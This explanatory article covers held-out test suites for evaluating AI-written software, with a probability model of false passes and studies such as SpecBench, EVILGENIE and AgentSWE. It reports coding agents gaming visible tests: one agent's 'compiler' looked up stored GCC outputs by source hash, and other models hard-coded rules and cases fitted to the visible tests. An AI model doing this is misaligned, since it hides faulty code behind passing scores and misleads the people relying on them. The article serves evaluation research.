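# Held-out test suites for checking AI-written software against its specification

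## What is a held-out test suite for AI-written software?

A held-out test suite is a set of tests that the writer of a program never sees and gets no results from while writing it. Someone runs the suite once, on the finished program, to judge whether the program meets its specification. The writer here is a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands. Given a task and some tests, the agent writes code, runs the tests, reads the failures and revises until the tests pass or its time runs out. Because the agent revises its code to pass those tests, a pass is weak evidence that the program handles inputs they don't cover. The held-out suite provides evidence from tests that the agent could not tailor its code to.

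### Tests, specifications and the agent's loop

A test consists of an input, an action to perform with it, and an expected result to compare with the actual one. In *MultiPL-E* (2022), a benchmark for code-writing models, each test is a single assertion that a function's output matches an expected value. Tests of larger programs have the same parts, though the action may be to start a server and send it forty requests.

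A specification states what the program must do. It may be a page of prose, a published standard or a working reference program whose behaviour the new one has to match. A test suite can also serve as a specification. *Automatic Software Repair* (2018), a bibliography of research on tools that fix bugs, defines a test suite as "an input-output based specification", which is accurate for a repair tool that has no other specification. But a test suite covers only the inputs it lists. Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* that someone can always construct a program that satisfies this partial specification but violates the full, unwritten one.

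The optimisation loop is the cycle in which test results influence the code. The simplest example is an agent that writes code, runs the tests and revises the code. Choosing the best of a hundred candidate programs by their test results also counts, as does training a model on those results. The held-out suite consists of tests kept out of this loop, while the tests used in it are called the visible suite.

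A test suite can be inside the loop even if the text of its tests is hidden. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues describe an introductory C course in which students submitted homework to a server that ran a secret suite and reported only how many tests ran and how many passed. Students could resubmit as often as they liked before the deadline and use the count as a guide, so by the definition above the suite was inside their loop.

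### A date parser

Take a specification of three sentences:

> `parse_date` takes a string in the form YYYY-MM-DD and returns the year, month and day as integers. It ignores spaces before and after the date. It raises an error if the string does not name a real calendar day.

An agent receives this text and two visible tests, and delivers the following program:

```python
def parse_date(s):
    year, month, day = int(s[0:4]), int(s[5:7]), int(s[8:10])
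    if month < 1 or month > 12 or day < 1 or day > 31:
        raise ValueError
    return (year, month, day)
```

The program cuts the string at fixed positions, rejects impossible months and any day above 31, and returns the three numbers. Meanwhile, someone else has written two more tests from the same three sentences and hidden them from the agent. The action in all four tests is a call to `parse_date`.

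| Suite | Input | Expected result | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | `"2024-03-15"` | (2024, 3, 15) | returns (2024, 3, 15): pass |
| Visible | `"2024-13-01"` | error | raises an error: pass |
| Held-out | `"2023-02-29"` | error | returns (2023, 2, 29): fail |
| Held-out | `" 2024-02-29 "` | (2024, 2, 29) | raises an error: fail |

February 2023 had 28 days, but the program does not account for month lengths. In the last row, the leading space shifts every character by one place, so the program reads the month as 0 and rejects a valid date.

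Neither held-out test adds a requirement, so a programmer who carefully followed the three sentences would pass both without knowing they existed. If a test did add a requirement, a failure might reflect a problem with the test rather than the software.

This program is ordinary unfinished work that passes the visible tests, not a deliberate cheat. A cheating program could return (2024, 3, 15) for that one string and raise an error for everything else, and it would also pass both visible tests. It would do better than the unfinished program on the two held-out tests, but only because an error happens to be the right answer for 29 February 2023. Two held-out tests are enough to show that both programs are faulty, but far too few to rank them.

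### Notation and scoring

Write S for the specification, V for the visible suite, H for the held-out suite and c for a candidate program. Let v(c) be the fraction of the tests in V that c passes, and h(c) the fraction of those in H. These are the two pass rates, and the gap is their difference in percentage points:

gap(c) = v(c) − h(c)

For the date parser, v(c) is 100% and h(c) is 0%, so the gap is 100 points. The cheat has a gap of 50 points. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) defines the same quantity for a benchmark of 30 much larger programs.

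One way to get the two suites is to split an existing one. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) took 154 hard programming problems and removed a random 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, without telling the agent. The agent works in a directory that holds the problem statement, a solution template, the remaining test cases and a script that runs them. When a test fails, the script prints the input, the program's output and the expected output. After the agent finishes, its program is checked against all the test cases, including the removed ones. The program either passes every test, fails a visible test, or passes the visible tests but fails at least one held-out test. Gabor and colleagues treat the last result as a possible case of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure stands for. It is not proof, because an honest program,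 such as the date parser above, can get the same result by missing an edge case.

A held-out suite can also exist without a visible suite. The benchmark in *Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, October 2026) gives an agent a requirements document, a description of the interfaces and an empty workspace, and asks it to deliver a complete software repository. The agent can write its own tests, but the benchmark's acceptance tests are added only after submission, in a fresh container, and the agent never sees their results. With no visible suite, h(c) can be measured but the gap cannot. One of the tasks is a real library that parses a configuration format. It must let a caller supply a custom converter for decimal numbers without affecting how the parser reads whole numbers. As in the date example, the hidden tests turn that requirement into specific checks. They pass in an exact-decimal converter,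 parse 0.1, and check that the result is exactly 0.1, with no intermediate rounding, and that whole numbers bypass the converter.

Yang and colleagues also score differently. They give a submission credit only if it passes every hidden test, whereas a pass rate would give it partial credit. Of 121 submissions that failed on the hidden tests, 95 passed at least 90% of them and would be near misses if scored by pass rate. Users might prefer the all-or-nothing rule because a single failed test can reflect a serious fault, such as invoices that break every leap year.

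### Held-out tests and held-out tasks

Machine-learning benchmarks commonly hold out whole tasks. A developer trains a model on one set of problems and scores it on another set that played no part in the training. APPS, a collection of coding problems used in the experiments in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), has 5,000 problems for training and 5,000 for testing, and every problem has its own unit tests (short tests of a single piece of code). The held-out problems test whether a model can solve problems it has not trained on, while each problem's unit tests check whether a particular solution does what the problem statement requires.

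A good answer to one of these questions does not settle the other. A model that has never been trained on a date-parsing task can still write the faulty parser above if it has two visible tests to aim at, so strictly separating training tasks from evaluation tasks does not prevent that failure. Yang and colleagues deliberately drew their first 11 tasks from well-known open-source projects that current models have very likely seen in training, but kept the acceptance tests hidden. Passing all the tests for one of those tasks is evidence that the delivered repository behaves as specified, but much weaker evidence that the agent could build something unfamiliar.

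The vocabulary can be confusing because both practices use words such as "validation" and "test" for their two halves, as Zhao and colleagues warn. A company choosing between models mostly wants to know how they perform on unseen tasks, while someone deciding whether to put a particular program into use needs held-out tests for that program.

### Where the idea comes from

The practice of fitting a model to one set of data and testing it on another comes from machine learning. A model can memorise its training examples, a problem called overfitting, so its score on them overstates how well it will do on new ones. The same reasoning entered software engineering through automatic program repair, in which a tool searches for a change that makes a buggy program pass a given set of tests.

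GenProg, a repair system from 2009, did that search with an evolutionary algorithm. It generates random patches, scores each by which tests the patched program passes, keeps and recombines the better ones, and repeats until a patch passes every test or time runs out. Le Goues and colleagues, who built GenProg, recall that using only tests to judge correctness was controversial at the time. The system did scale, with 55 claimed repairs out of 105 bugs in its largest evaluation, according to *Automatic Software Repair*.

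Weimer's 2013 keynote, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, describes a trial at MIT Lincoln Labs in which the repair tool GenProg tried to fix a faulty sorting program. The tests checked only that the output was in order, so GenProg passed them by making the program always return an empty list, which has no elements out of order. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) retells the case and attributes it to people writing tests with human programmers in mind. No human would submit that program, so nobody had thought to check that the output contained the numbers from the input.

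Weimer gave other examples. A small web server had five tests and a security hole in how it handled POST requests, which browsers use to submit forms. GenProg closed the hole by removing support for POST. In another experiment, the tests compared the program's output file with a trusted copy, and the winning patch deleted the trusted copy and printed nothing.

Weimer blamed poor tests and reported that adding more gave better repairs. For the web server, a sixth test was enough. But the repair search also tries to pass each added test, so a pass still reveals little about the inputs that remain untested. In 2015, Smith and colleagues instead gave each program a second test suite that the repair tool never received. Borrowing terms from machine learning, they called the suite used to build the patch training data and the suite used to evaluate it held-out data.

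Smith and colleagues used 998 buggy versions of six student programs, with two test suites for each program. The course instructor had written one suite from the assignment text. The researchers generated the other, the held-out suite, from the instructor's solution, using a tool that looks for inputs to exercise every branch of the code. GenProg patches that passed all the instructor's tests passed a median of 75.0% of the held-out tests, which is a gap of 25 points in the notation above. The instructor's solutions are 13 to 24 lines long, and the researchers acknowledge that such small programs limit how far the result generalizes. They found that students also overfitted to the tests when fixing their own bugs, and that neither of the two repair tools in the main experiments did significantly better than the students.

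Other studies of repair tools found similarly poor results. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined the published patches of GenProg and two related tools and judged the overwhelming majority incorrect. Most of the patches did not even produce the right outputs on the tests used to validate them, but had been accepted because of errors in the evaluation software. *High-Quality Automated Program Repair* (2021) reports that, across four tools, between 13.8% and 41.6% of each tool's patches passed every test in an independent suite.

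Hidden tests became a common way to evaluate code written by language models from 2021. That year, Chen and colleagues released HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. The model received the first line of a function and a description of what it should do, and its program counted as correct if it passed all the tests. Earlier evaluations had mostly measured how similar the text of generated code was to a reference solution, which is unreliable because correct programs can look very different. In 2022, *MultiPL-E* called a suite of hidden unit tests the best way to evaluate generated code.

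In that setting, "hidden" meant little more than "absent from the prompt". The model wrote its answer in one go and ran nothing, so test results could not influence the answer. Results in Chen and colleagues show that using tests to choose among attempts is enough to change this. Their best model solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt at each, and 77.5% with 100 attempts at each when the unit tests were used to pick out the attempt that passed. In the second case, the same tests are used to choose the program and to judge it, so they are no longer held out. The paper likens this to a choice by "an oracle with prior knowledge of the unit tests". When the choice among the 100 attempts was based on the model's own probabilities and the tests were used only for judging, the model solved 44.5%.

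## Why do visible tests stop measuring correctness once an agent optimises against them?

Passing the visible tests is good evidence that a program is correct if its author never looked at them. The evidence is weaker when an agent keeps trying until something passes, because the agent may stop at a wrong program whose faults the tests miss. More attempts make the agent more likely to find a correct program, but also more likely to find a wrong one that passes. When correct programs are rare, most searches end with a wrong program that passes.

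### The chance that a passing program is correct

Suppose an agent makes independent attempts at a task and delivers the first one that passes every visible test. Each attempt is correct with probability p. Correct attempts always pass, and wrong ones pass with probability a. We call a wrong attempt that passes a false pass.

Each attempt then has three possible outcomes:

- It is correct and passes, with probability p.
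- It is wrong and passes, with probability (1 − p)a.
- It is wrong and fails, with probability (1 − p)(1 − a), and the agent tries again.

The agent stops at the first pass, so the chance that the delivered program is correct equals the share of correct programs among all those that pass:

P(correct | pass) = p / (p + (1 − p)a)

If 2% of attempts at a hard task are correct (p = 0.02) and the suite passes one wrong program in ten (a = 0.1), then 1,000 attempts produce 20 correct programs and 980 wrong ones, 98 of which pass. Of the 118 programs that pass, 20 are correct, or 17%.

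The number of attempts does not appear in the formula. Trying again does not make a passing program any more trustworthy. It only makes it more likely that some program passes:

| Attempts allowed | Correct program accepted | Wrong program accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% | 88% |
| 5 | 8% | 39% | 53% |
| 20 | 16% | 76% | 8% |
| 100 | 17% | 83% | under 0.01% |

With one attempt, the visible suite correctly rejects the program in 88% of tasks, and the developer knows that there is nothing to use yet. With 20 attempts, most of those tasks end with an incorrect program that passes the visible suite.

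Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the general form of this result. If s is the chance that a single attempt passes, here p + (1 − p)a, then the chance of delivering a correct program within N attempts is

(p / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor is the share of passing programs that are correct, and the second is the chance that any program passes. As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and the success rate levels off at the first factor, which is 17% in the example. A full set of 20 attempts would contain at least one correct program in 33% of tasks, but in about half of those tasks a wrong program passes first and the agent delivers it instead. Iyengar's version of the formula also covers tests that sometimes reject correct programs.

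On the same tasks and with the same suite, 71% of the programs that a better agent (p = 0.2) delivers are correct, compared with 17% for the weaker agent. But when both agents are allowed 100 attempts, they finish practically every task with a perfect visible score, so the visible suite can't distinguish them. It could easily have done so on their first attempts.

### Harder tasks and agents that revise

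Real tasks vary in difficulty, which makes a pass after many attempts less trustworthy than an early one. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this variation for Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, on the HumanEval problems. The model wrote a correct program 87% of the time on the easier 58% of tasks and 13% of the time on the harder 42%. About a quarter of its wrong programs passed the tests.

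With those values in the formula, 16% of the programs accepted on the first attempt are wrong, compared with 42% on the second and 58% on the third. The share rises, even though the model gets no worse, because first attempts finish most of the easy tasks and 83% of the tasks that reach a second attempt are hard. If delivering a wrong program does as much harm as delivering a correct one does good, the third attempt is harmful on balance, even if computing time is ignored.

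Harder tasks also limit the supply of correct programs. In Iyengar's example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answers problems from MATH, a set of mathematics problems, correctly 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would produce at least one right answer for 96% of them. With the measured solve rates, the figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

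Stroebl and colleagues checked the effect directly by generating at least 200 programs per task and model and selecting those that passed HumanEval's original tests. They then ran the selected programs on HumanEval+, which adds many more tests to the same problems. One false pass was supposed to return only the positive numbers from a list, but it also turned decimals into integers, which the original tests missed because they contained only integers. Weaker models produced false passes at a higher rate, so high that some could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited tries. When the harm from a wrong program was set at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison. Much of the effect came from a subset of tasks with particularly poor tests, so a single value of *a* for a whole benchmark hides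 a lot of variation between tasks.

Coding agents, however, usually read the test failures and revise their program instead of making independent attempts. This can raise p, which is why developers let agents run tests. It can also raise a, because the agent aims each edit at the tests its program fails, and an edit can make a test pass without fixing the fault behind the failure.

The balance between the two is easier to see in odds. A pass multiplies the odds that a program is correct by 1/a. With p = 0.02, the odds start at 1 to 49. A suite with a = 0.1 multiplies them by ten, to 10 to 49, which is the 17% above. If the agent gets so good at satisfying the tests that every wrong program it delivers passes, then a = 1, and a pass leaves the odds unchanged even though the tests are the same.

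This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Zhao and colleagues apply the law to test pass rates in their SpecBench study. A visible suite can still be quite useful after it becomes a target. If half of an agent's attempts are correct (p = 0.5) and the share of incorrect attempts that pass stays at 10% (a = 0.1), then 91% of its passing programs are correct. But neither p nor a can be worked out from a perfect visible score.

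### Adding a held-out suite

Now run a held-out suite once on the delivered program, and assume again that correct programs always pass. Let b be the chance that a wrong program passes the held-out suite, given that it has already passed the visible one. The share of correct programs among those that pass both is

p / (p + (1 − p)ab)

In the example, 118 programs passed the visible suite, of which 20 were correct and 98 were wrong. Suppose that wrong programs pass the held-out suite 10% of the time, regardless of how they did on the visible suite. About 10 of the wrong programs then pass both suites, along with the 20 correct ones, so a program that passes both has a 67% chance of being correct.

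But those 98 programs all have faults that the visible tests miss, and a held-out suite that covers much the same inputs will miss many of the same faults. If 60% of the 98 pass it, 59 wrong programs remain alongside the 20 correct ones, and only 25% of the remaining programs are correct. The held-out suite might still reject nine out of ten wrong programs picked at random, but that helps little here because the visible suite has already removed most of the programs that the held-out suite would reject.

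The held-out tests need to catch faults that the visible tests miss. Hiding tests prevents the agent from fitting its code to them, but it doesn't make them detect those faults.

Checks can share large blind spots. Iyengar found that when eight language models judged answers to MATH-500, another set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. The figure does not carry over to test suites, but it shows how badly an assumption of independence can fail. Adding more checks of the same kind can even reduce reliability. When several judges vote, wrong acceptances can increase by a larger factor than right ones, which lowers the share of accepted answers that are correct. Iyengar found this on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of science questions.

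### Two C compilers

One SpecBench task is to write a C compiler. The agent gets 46 visible tests, and Zhao and colleagues hold back another 299.

In one run, OpenAI's coding agent Codex worked inside AIDE, a search program that manages many versions of a codebase. At each step, AIDE picks a promising version and has the agent write a new draft, fix a bug or improve the code. It ranks the versions by their scores on the visible tests. At one point, Codex produced a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones.

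Later, Codex found a way to avoid compiling anything. It ran the visible test programs through GCC, a standard compiler already installed on the machine, and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. The table is indexed by a hash of each program's source code (a short fingerprint computed from the text). The resulting "compiler" hashes its input, looks up the stored output and emits code that prints it. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

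AIDE chose the lookup table because it selects the program with the highest visible-test score, and the lookup table scored 97% to the other program's 53%. On the held-out tests, the lookup table scored 0% and the other program 43%. The search had found a much better program and discarded it, so this run needed a better criterion for choosing among programs more than it needed a more capable agent. Zhao and colleagues report that deliberate exploits of this kind were rare among the programs they inspected.

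Almost any unseen test would have exposed the table, even a few withheld at random from the visible suite, because the table has no entry for a program that Codex never ran. Ordinary blind spots are harder to find, as a different compiler on the same task shows.

Claude's C Compiler is a 186,000-line program that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under continuous human supervision. Its development relied on the GCC torture test suite, a collection of over 900 C programs for testing compilers, and it passes all of them. When Zhao and colleagues ran it on the SpecBench task, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points.

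The compiler handled valid programs well, passing over 97% of the held-out tests that combine several language features. Nearly all of the gap came from 61 held-out tests in which the compiler must reject invalid C. The compiler accepted a call with three arguments to a function that takes two, a variable declared twice in the same scope, and a `break` statement outside any loop. The torture suite checks that valid programs produce the right output, but not that invalid ones produce an error.

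Holding back a random third of the torture suite during development would not have revealed this, because those tests would also have contained only valid programs. Of the 299 held-out tests in SpecBench, 150 come from the torture suite, which this compiler had already passed in full. The useful tests checked a part of the C standard that the developers' suite ignored.

In EVILGENIE, Gabor and colleagues held out tests by splitting a single suite at random. They report that these tests only minimally improved the detection of reward hacking, while a language model judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases. This suggests that random removal is a weak way to choose held-out tests. It is not evidence against held-out tests in general, because the study looked at whether agents had cheated, not whether their programs were correct.

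### What happens over a longer search

The lookup table comes from a single run. An earlier study by the same group at Weco AI, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, followed many runs over 100 steps of optimisation each, using three models (Gemini-3-Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude-Opus-4.5) and two benchmarks. In each case, the agent saw a public score while the researchers kept a second score private.

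On KernelBench, the agent tried to speed up 43 GPU kernels, small routines that run on graphics processors. The public score measured the kernel's speed on its own, and the private score measured the speed of a complete model-training job that used the kernel. On ALE-Bench, the agent wrote programs for ten problems such as scheduling and packing. The public score came from a small set of test cases and the private score from the full set.

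Zhao and colleagues counted a run as reward hacking if the public score improved and the private score did not. By that definition, 73.8% of the KernelBench optimisations and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench ones were reward hacking. The divergence on KernelBench more than doubled as the search got longer, from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100, though the paper describes these percentages in one place as a share of tasks and in another as the difference between public and private success rates.

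Both benchmarks measured speed or solution quality rather than conformance to a specification, so a program with a poor private score in this study may still be correct. The label also seems too broad for KernelBench, since an agent can speed up a kernel without cheating and leave a training job's total time unchanged because the kernel accounts for so little of it. The growth between steps 10 and 100 is therefore more informative than the 73.8%, and is consistent with a search that finds most of its real improvements early. Later SpecBench runs, which did measure conformance, were less regular, but more search did not reliably remove the gap there either.

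The researchers also asked the agent to review its own history for signs that it was exploiting the benchmark. When each improvement in the public score triggered a review, the hacking rate fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on KernelBench but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on ALE-Bench. The public score still determined which program was selected, so a program that exploited it could still be chosen.

### Overfitting in program repair

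Researchers in automatic program repair encountered the same problem years before coding agents. They say a patch overfits if it passes the tests used to build it but doesn't properly fix the program.

Published estimates of how often this happens are high. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) cites a study by Le and colleagues in which 73% to 81% of patches for two collections of buggy C programs overfitted. It also reports overfitting rates of 92% to 98% for the three tools that Qi and colleagues re-examined. The second range probably overstates the effect, since many of those tools' patches had not passed the tests used for the repair.

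In 2015, Smith and colleagues tested TrpAutoRepair as well as GenProg. TrpAutoRepair tries random single edits until one passes every visible test, which is about as close as a real tool comes to the independent attempts in the formula above. Its patches passed a mean of 72.1% of the held-out tests and a median of 75.0%, the same median as GenProg's.

Smith and colleagues also compared each program before and after repair. When the original program already passed most of the tests, TrpAutoRepair's patch often made it perform worse on the held-out suite. A nearly correct program has a lot of working behaviour that a patch can break, and the search checked only the behaviour that the visible tests exercised.

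The patches passed more held-out tests when the researchers gave the tools a larger share of the instructor's tests (25%, 50%, 75% or all of them). In terms of the formula, a fuller suite lowers a. The source of the tests also mattered. Patches built against the instructor's tests, which came from the assignment text, did fairly well on the tests generated from the instructor's solution. When the researchers swapped the suites, using the generated tests for repair and the instructor's tests for evaluation, the results were much worse. The same two suites can therefore give quite different gaps depending on which one the agent sees.

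Yu (2018), in *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation*, tried to reduce overfitting to thin test suites by automatically generating more tests for a repair tool called Nopol. The extra tests were effective at preventing patches that broke working features, but they did little about patches that fixed only part of the bug. The obstacle is the oracle problem: a tool can generate inputs easily, but it still needs a source for the right outputs. One option is to use the unpatched program's outputs. This protects features that already work, but on inputs that trigger the bug, the expected output will be wrong.

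*The Undecidability of Overfitting in Automated Program Repair* (2026) takes a more pessimistic view, presenting overfitting as an inherent consequence of judging programs by tests when no full specification is available, rather than a defect that better tools will remove. In the formula, this would mean that a never reaches zero, but its size still matters a great deal. With p = 0.02, cutting a from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the share of correct programs among those that pass from 17% to 67%, as long as the improved suite still misses only 1% of wrong programs after the agent has used its whole budget trying to pass it.

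## What does a gap between visible and held-out scores mean?

If the held-out tests are sound, a program that passes every visible test but only a third of the held-out ones does not meet its specification. The agent may have fitted its code to the visible tests, or the held-out tests may be harder to pass, and the two scores alone are not enough to tell which. SpecBench, the benchmark that exposed the lookup-table compiler, treats the gap as a measure of reward hacking. Its results are good evidence that visible scores overstate how well programs work, but much weaker evidence that agents game the tests.

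### The SpecBench experiment

Zhao and colleagues released SpecBench in May 2026. In each of its 30 tasks, an agent must build a complete piece of systems software in C, Python or Go. The reference implementations range from about 1,500 lines for a JSON parser to about 110,000 for an operating-system kernel. Other tasks include a spreadsheet engine, a Game Boy emulator, a version of Git and a SQL database.

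For each task, the agent gets a prose specification, starter code with unfinished functions and a visible suite. Each visible test checks one feature. The held-out suite is mainly composition tests, which use several features together. For the SQL database, the visible tests cover SELECT, JOIN, GROUP BY and HAVING separately, while a held-out test may combine all four in one query. The reference implementation passes both suites, so a single program can satisfy all the tests.

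Each run combined a coding agent with a search strategy that determines which version of the code the agent works on next. The agents were Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex (December 2025), Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), and OpenCode, an open-source agent that ran models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax.

The search strategies were AIDE and two simpler ones, Linear and Autoresearch. Linear repeatedly revises a single version and delivers the last revision. Autoresearch also follows a single line of revisions, but delivers the version with the best visible score. The agent had ten minutes for each step, or twenty on the compiler tasks, and the study took about 2,000 runs.

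### Visible scores near the ceiling

In most settings, the agents passed nearly all the visible tests but scored much lower on the held-out tests. Claude Code had a gap of 43 to 48 points under all three search strategies. Codex did best on the held-out tests with AIDE and had its largest gap with Autoresearch. The pattern was reversed for OpenCode, which had its largest gap with AIDE. No strategy consistently produced a smaller gap than the others, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters more than the choice of strategy.

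Models with low and high scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had almost the same visible scores, but the weaker models did much worse on the held-out tests. The gap was smaller for stronger models, but no model's gap was zero. MMLU is only a rough measure of coding ability, and a strong model can still have a very large gap. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 had a gap of more than 40 points.

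The gap also grew with the size of the task. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks with reference implementations under 10,000 lines, and 100 points on those over 25,000 lines. Zhao and colleagues fitted a line to the 90th percentile of the gap, the level that only a tenth of runs exceed, and found that it rises by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code (their abstract gives 28). At that rate, the figure would be about 50 points higher for the kernel than for the JSON parser. But size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Some small tasks involve awkward interactions between features, and some large ones split neatly into separate parts.

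Zhao and colleagues attribute the trend to the number of possible feature interactions, which grows much faster than the number of visible tests. In SpecBench, the tasks in the largest group have about nine times as much code as those in the smallest, but almost the same average number of visible tests. Part of the trend may therefore come from having fewer tests relative to the amount of code. A team that added tests as its program grew might see a smaller increase.

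Longer searches did not close the gap. The typical gap, measured as the average over the middle half of runs, stayed above zero at every step. Codex and Claude Code started with smaller gaps than OpenCode, but their gaps clearly grew later in the search. The typical gap rose under AIDE and Linear and stayed flatter under Autoresearch. In the worst runs, the gap often widened. This could happen if an agent keeps adding code for one failing visible test at a time and never improves the code that the features must share.

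### Programs whose features work only in isolation

Zhao and colleagues inspected some of the programs by hand and sorted them into genuine solutions, deliberate exploits, programs that miss edge cases, and programs with what they call feature isolation, where each feature works alone but the features don't share the information they need to work together. Programs that missed edge cases or showed feature isolation far outnumbered the deliberate exploits. Weaker models produced fewer genuine solutions and more feature isolation.

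Their example comes from the SQL task. Suppose a company wants to list its departments with more than five employees:

```sql
SELECT departments.name, COUNT(*)
FROM employees
JOIN departments ON employees.dept_id = departments.id
GROUP BY departments.name
HAVING COUNT(*) > 5;
```

To answer this, a database first joins the two tables, which gives every employee's row the columns of the matching department. It then groups the joined rows by department name, counts the rows in each group and discards the groups with five or fewer. Each step works on the output of the one before.

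Agents often wrote a separate piece of code for each command, and each piece passed its own visible tests. But the pieces shared no record of which columns existed after a join, what other names a query had given them, or what the running counts were. So when a query joined employees with departments and then grouped by a department column, the grouping code could not find that column.

One such program, a database, passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones, a gap of 65 points. The exact figure means little because the task has only 11 held-out tests, so each is worth about nine points. But the visible tests did miss a serious fault, since the database can't group the results of a join.

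### Does the gap measure reward hacking?

Zhao and colleagues argue that a positive gap between visible and held-out scores reflects an agent gaming the visible tests. The held-out tests add no requirements, because the specification covers every combination they test and states outright that people will use the finished system in ways that make its features interact. The requirements are also achievable, since the reference implementation passes every test. A program that conformed to the specification would therefore pass both suites.

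Most of this argument holds. If the held-out tests are correct, a program that fails one has a fault, and its author can't object that nobody asked for the feature. But an agent can leave a fault in a program without gaming the tests. Zhao and colleagues describe the SQL program as the natural result of working on one feature at a time, not as deliberate hacking.

Skalse and colleagues (2022) define reward hacking as optimising a stand-in for the real objective while making the real objective worse. The lookup-table compiler fits this definition well, since it raised the visible score and cut the held-out score to zero. The SQL program's final scores don't show a fall in the held-out score. The agent started from unfinished functions that could have passed very few tests, so both scores presumably rose during the run, and the visible score rose more.

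Harder tests alone can also produce a gap. Suppose that each feature in a program works in a fraction q of the new situations that a test might put it in, and that the agent has repaired every failure in the visible suite. The program then scores 100% on the visible tests and q on new tests of single features. A test that combines k features passes only if all of them work, which has probability q^k if their failures are independent. The gap splits into two parts:

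gap = (1 − q) + (q − q^k)

The first part arises because the agent repaired only the failures it could see. The second arises because the composition tests are harder, and it would exist even if the agent had never seen a test. With q = 0.9 and k = 4, the parts are 10 and 24 points, for a gap of 34.

This simple model also reproduces two of SpecBench's main findings without assuming any gaming. If a larger program needs eight features to work together instead of four, the gap grows from 34 to 57 points. If a stronger AI model writes features that work 98% of the time, the gap for four features shrinks to 8 points. These numbers are only illustrative, because real features do not fail independently, and in the SQL program they failed because they were combined. Still, one would expect honest but imperfect work to produce a gap that grows with program size and shrinks with the strength of the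 AI model.

A third suite, made up of hidden single-feature tests as easy as the visible ones, could separate the two parts. The drop from the visible suite to this one would measure how closely the agent had fitted its code to the tests it saw, and the further drop to the composition tests would measure difficulty. SpecBench reports only the total gap, but two of its side results suggest that difficulty matters a good deal. When Zhao and colleagues added composition tests to the visible suite, the gap barely changed on several tasks. Claude's C Compiler, which nobody had optimised against SpecBench, also had a gap.

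A small gap can also mislead, because a program that fails every test in both suites has no gap. On the C compiler task, the gaps in AIDE runs ranged from 0 to 99 points, with a median of 55, and the zeros came from compilers that did not work at all. A report therefore has to give the held-out score beside the gap, and the held-out score matters more for deciding whether to use a program.

Elsewhere in the paper, Zhao and colleagues describe the gap more modestly, as a measure of how much a visible score can overestimate a program's quality. Their data support that description well, and it may be enough for someone deciding whether to accept the program. Someone deciding what to fix also needs to know what caused the gap, because better instructions might help with an agent that cheats but will do little for one that can't yet design a database.

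### Held-out cases from the same pool

One part of *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, has the comparison that SpecBench lacks. In *AgentSWE*, coding agents build and improve other AI agents, which are programs that call a language model to do a recurring job such as translating scientific PDFs. The benchmark's main comparison is between five models run inside Codex, including GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

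In five of the 25 tasks, the coding agent starts from a working program and tries to raise its score on an existing benchmark. The visible and held-out cases come from the same pool, so neither set should be harder. On average, the delivered versions gained 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the held-out ones.

Some of that difference is probably luck. The benchmark delivers whichever version had the highest visible score, and programs built on language models score differently from one run to the next, so the winning version's visible score will often be above its average. But Wang and colleagues also found code fitted to the visible cases in 14 of the 25 runs on these tasks. On one benchmark, two DeepSeek models wrote keyword rules that sent each job to ready-made instructions for the types of job in the visible cases. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's version gained 59.4 points on those cases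 and lost 15.1 on the held-out ones. Performance on the real objective got worse as the visible score improved, which fits the stricter definition of reward hacking even if the model didn't intend to cheat.

The gaps were larger and harder to interpret when the agents built something from scratch. The agent saw two example cases, and the six held-out cases also covered stated requirements that the examples left out. Eleven runs finished with a visible score of at least 90 out of 100 but averaged 9.9 on the held-out cases. One of these programs had its two visible cases hard-coded. Many other programs had more basic failures. Across all the from-scratch runs, 58% of the held-out executions that Wang and colleagues traced failed a validity check, nearly always because the program crashed or ran out of time. A language model also graded the output against a rubric, which adds grading errors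 to the scores.

A single run is a poor guide to how an agent usually performs. When GPT-5.6 Sol added the same feature to a tutoring program three times under identical conditions, the held-out scores were 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5. One run alone could have shown either a large or a modest gap between visible and held-out scores.

### Checking each program for cheating

In EVILGENIE, Gabor and colleagues first examined individual programs to find out whether the agent had cheated, then checked how well a gap predicted cheating. Their 154 problems come from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. The agents had ten minutes per problem and could edit anything in the working directory, including the visible tests and the script that ran them. The main comparison used three products with models from 2025: Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini CLI with Gemini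 2.5 Pro.

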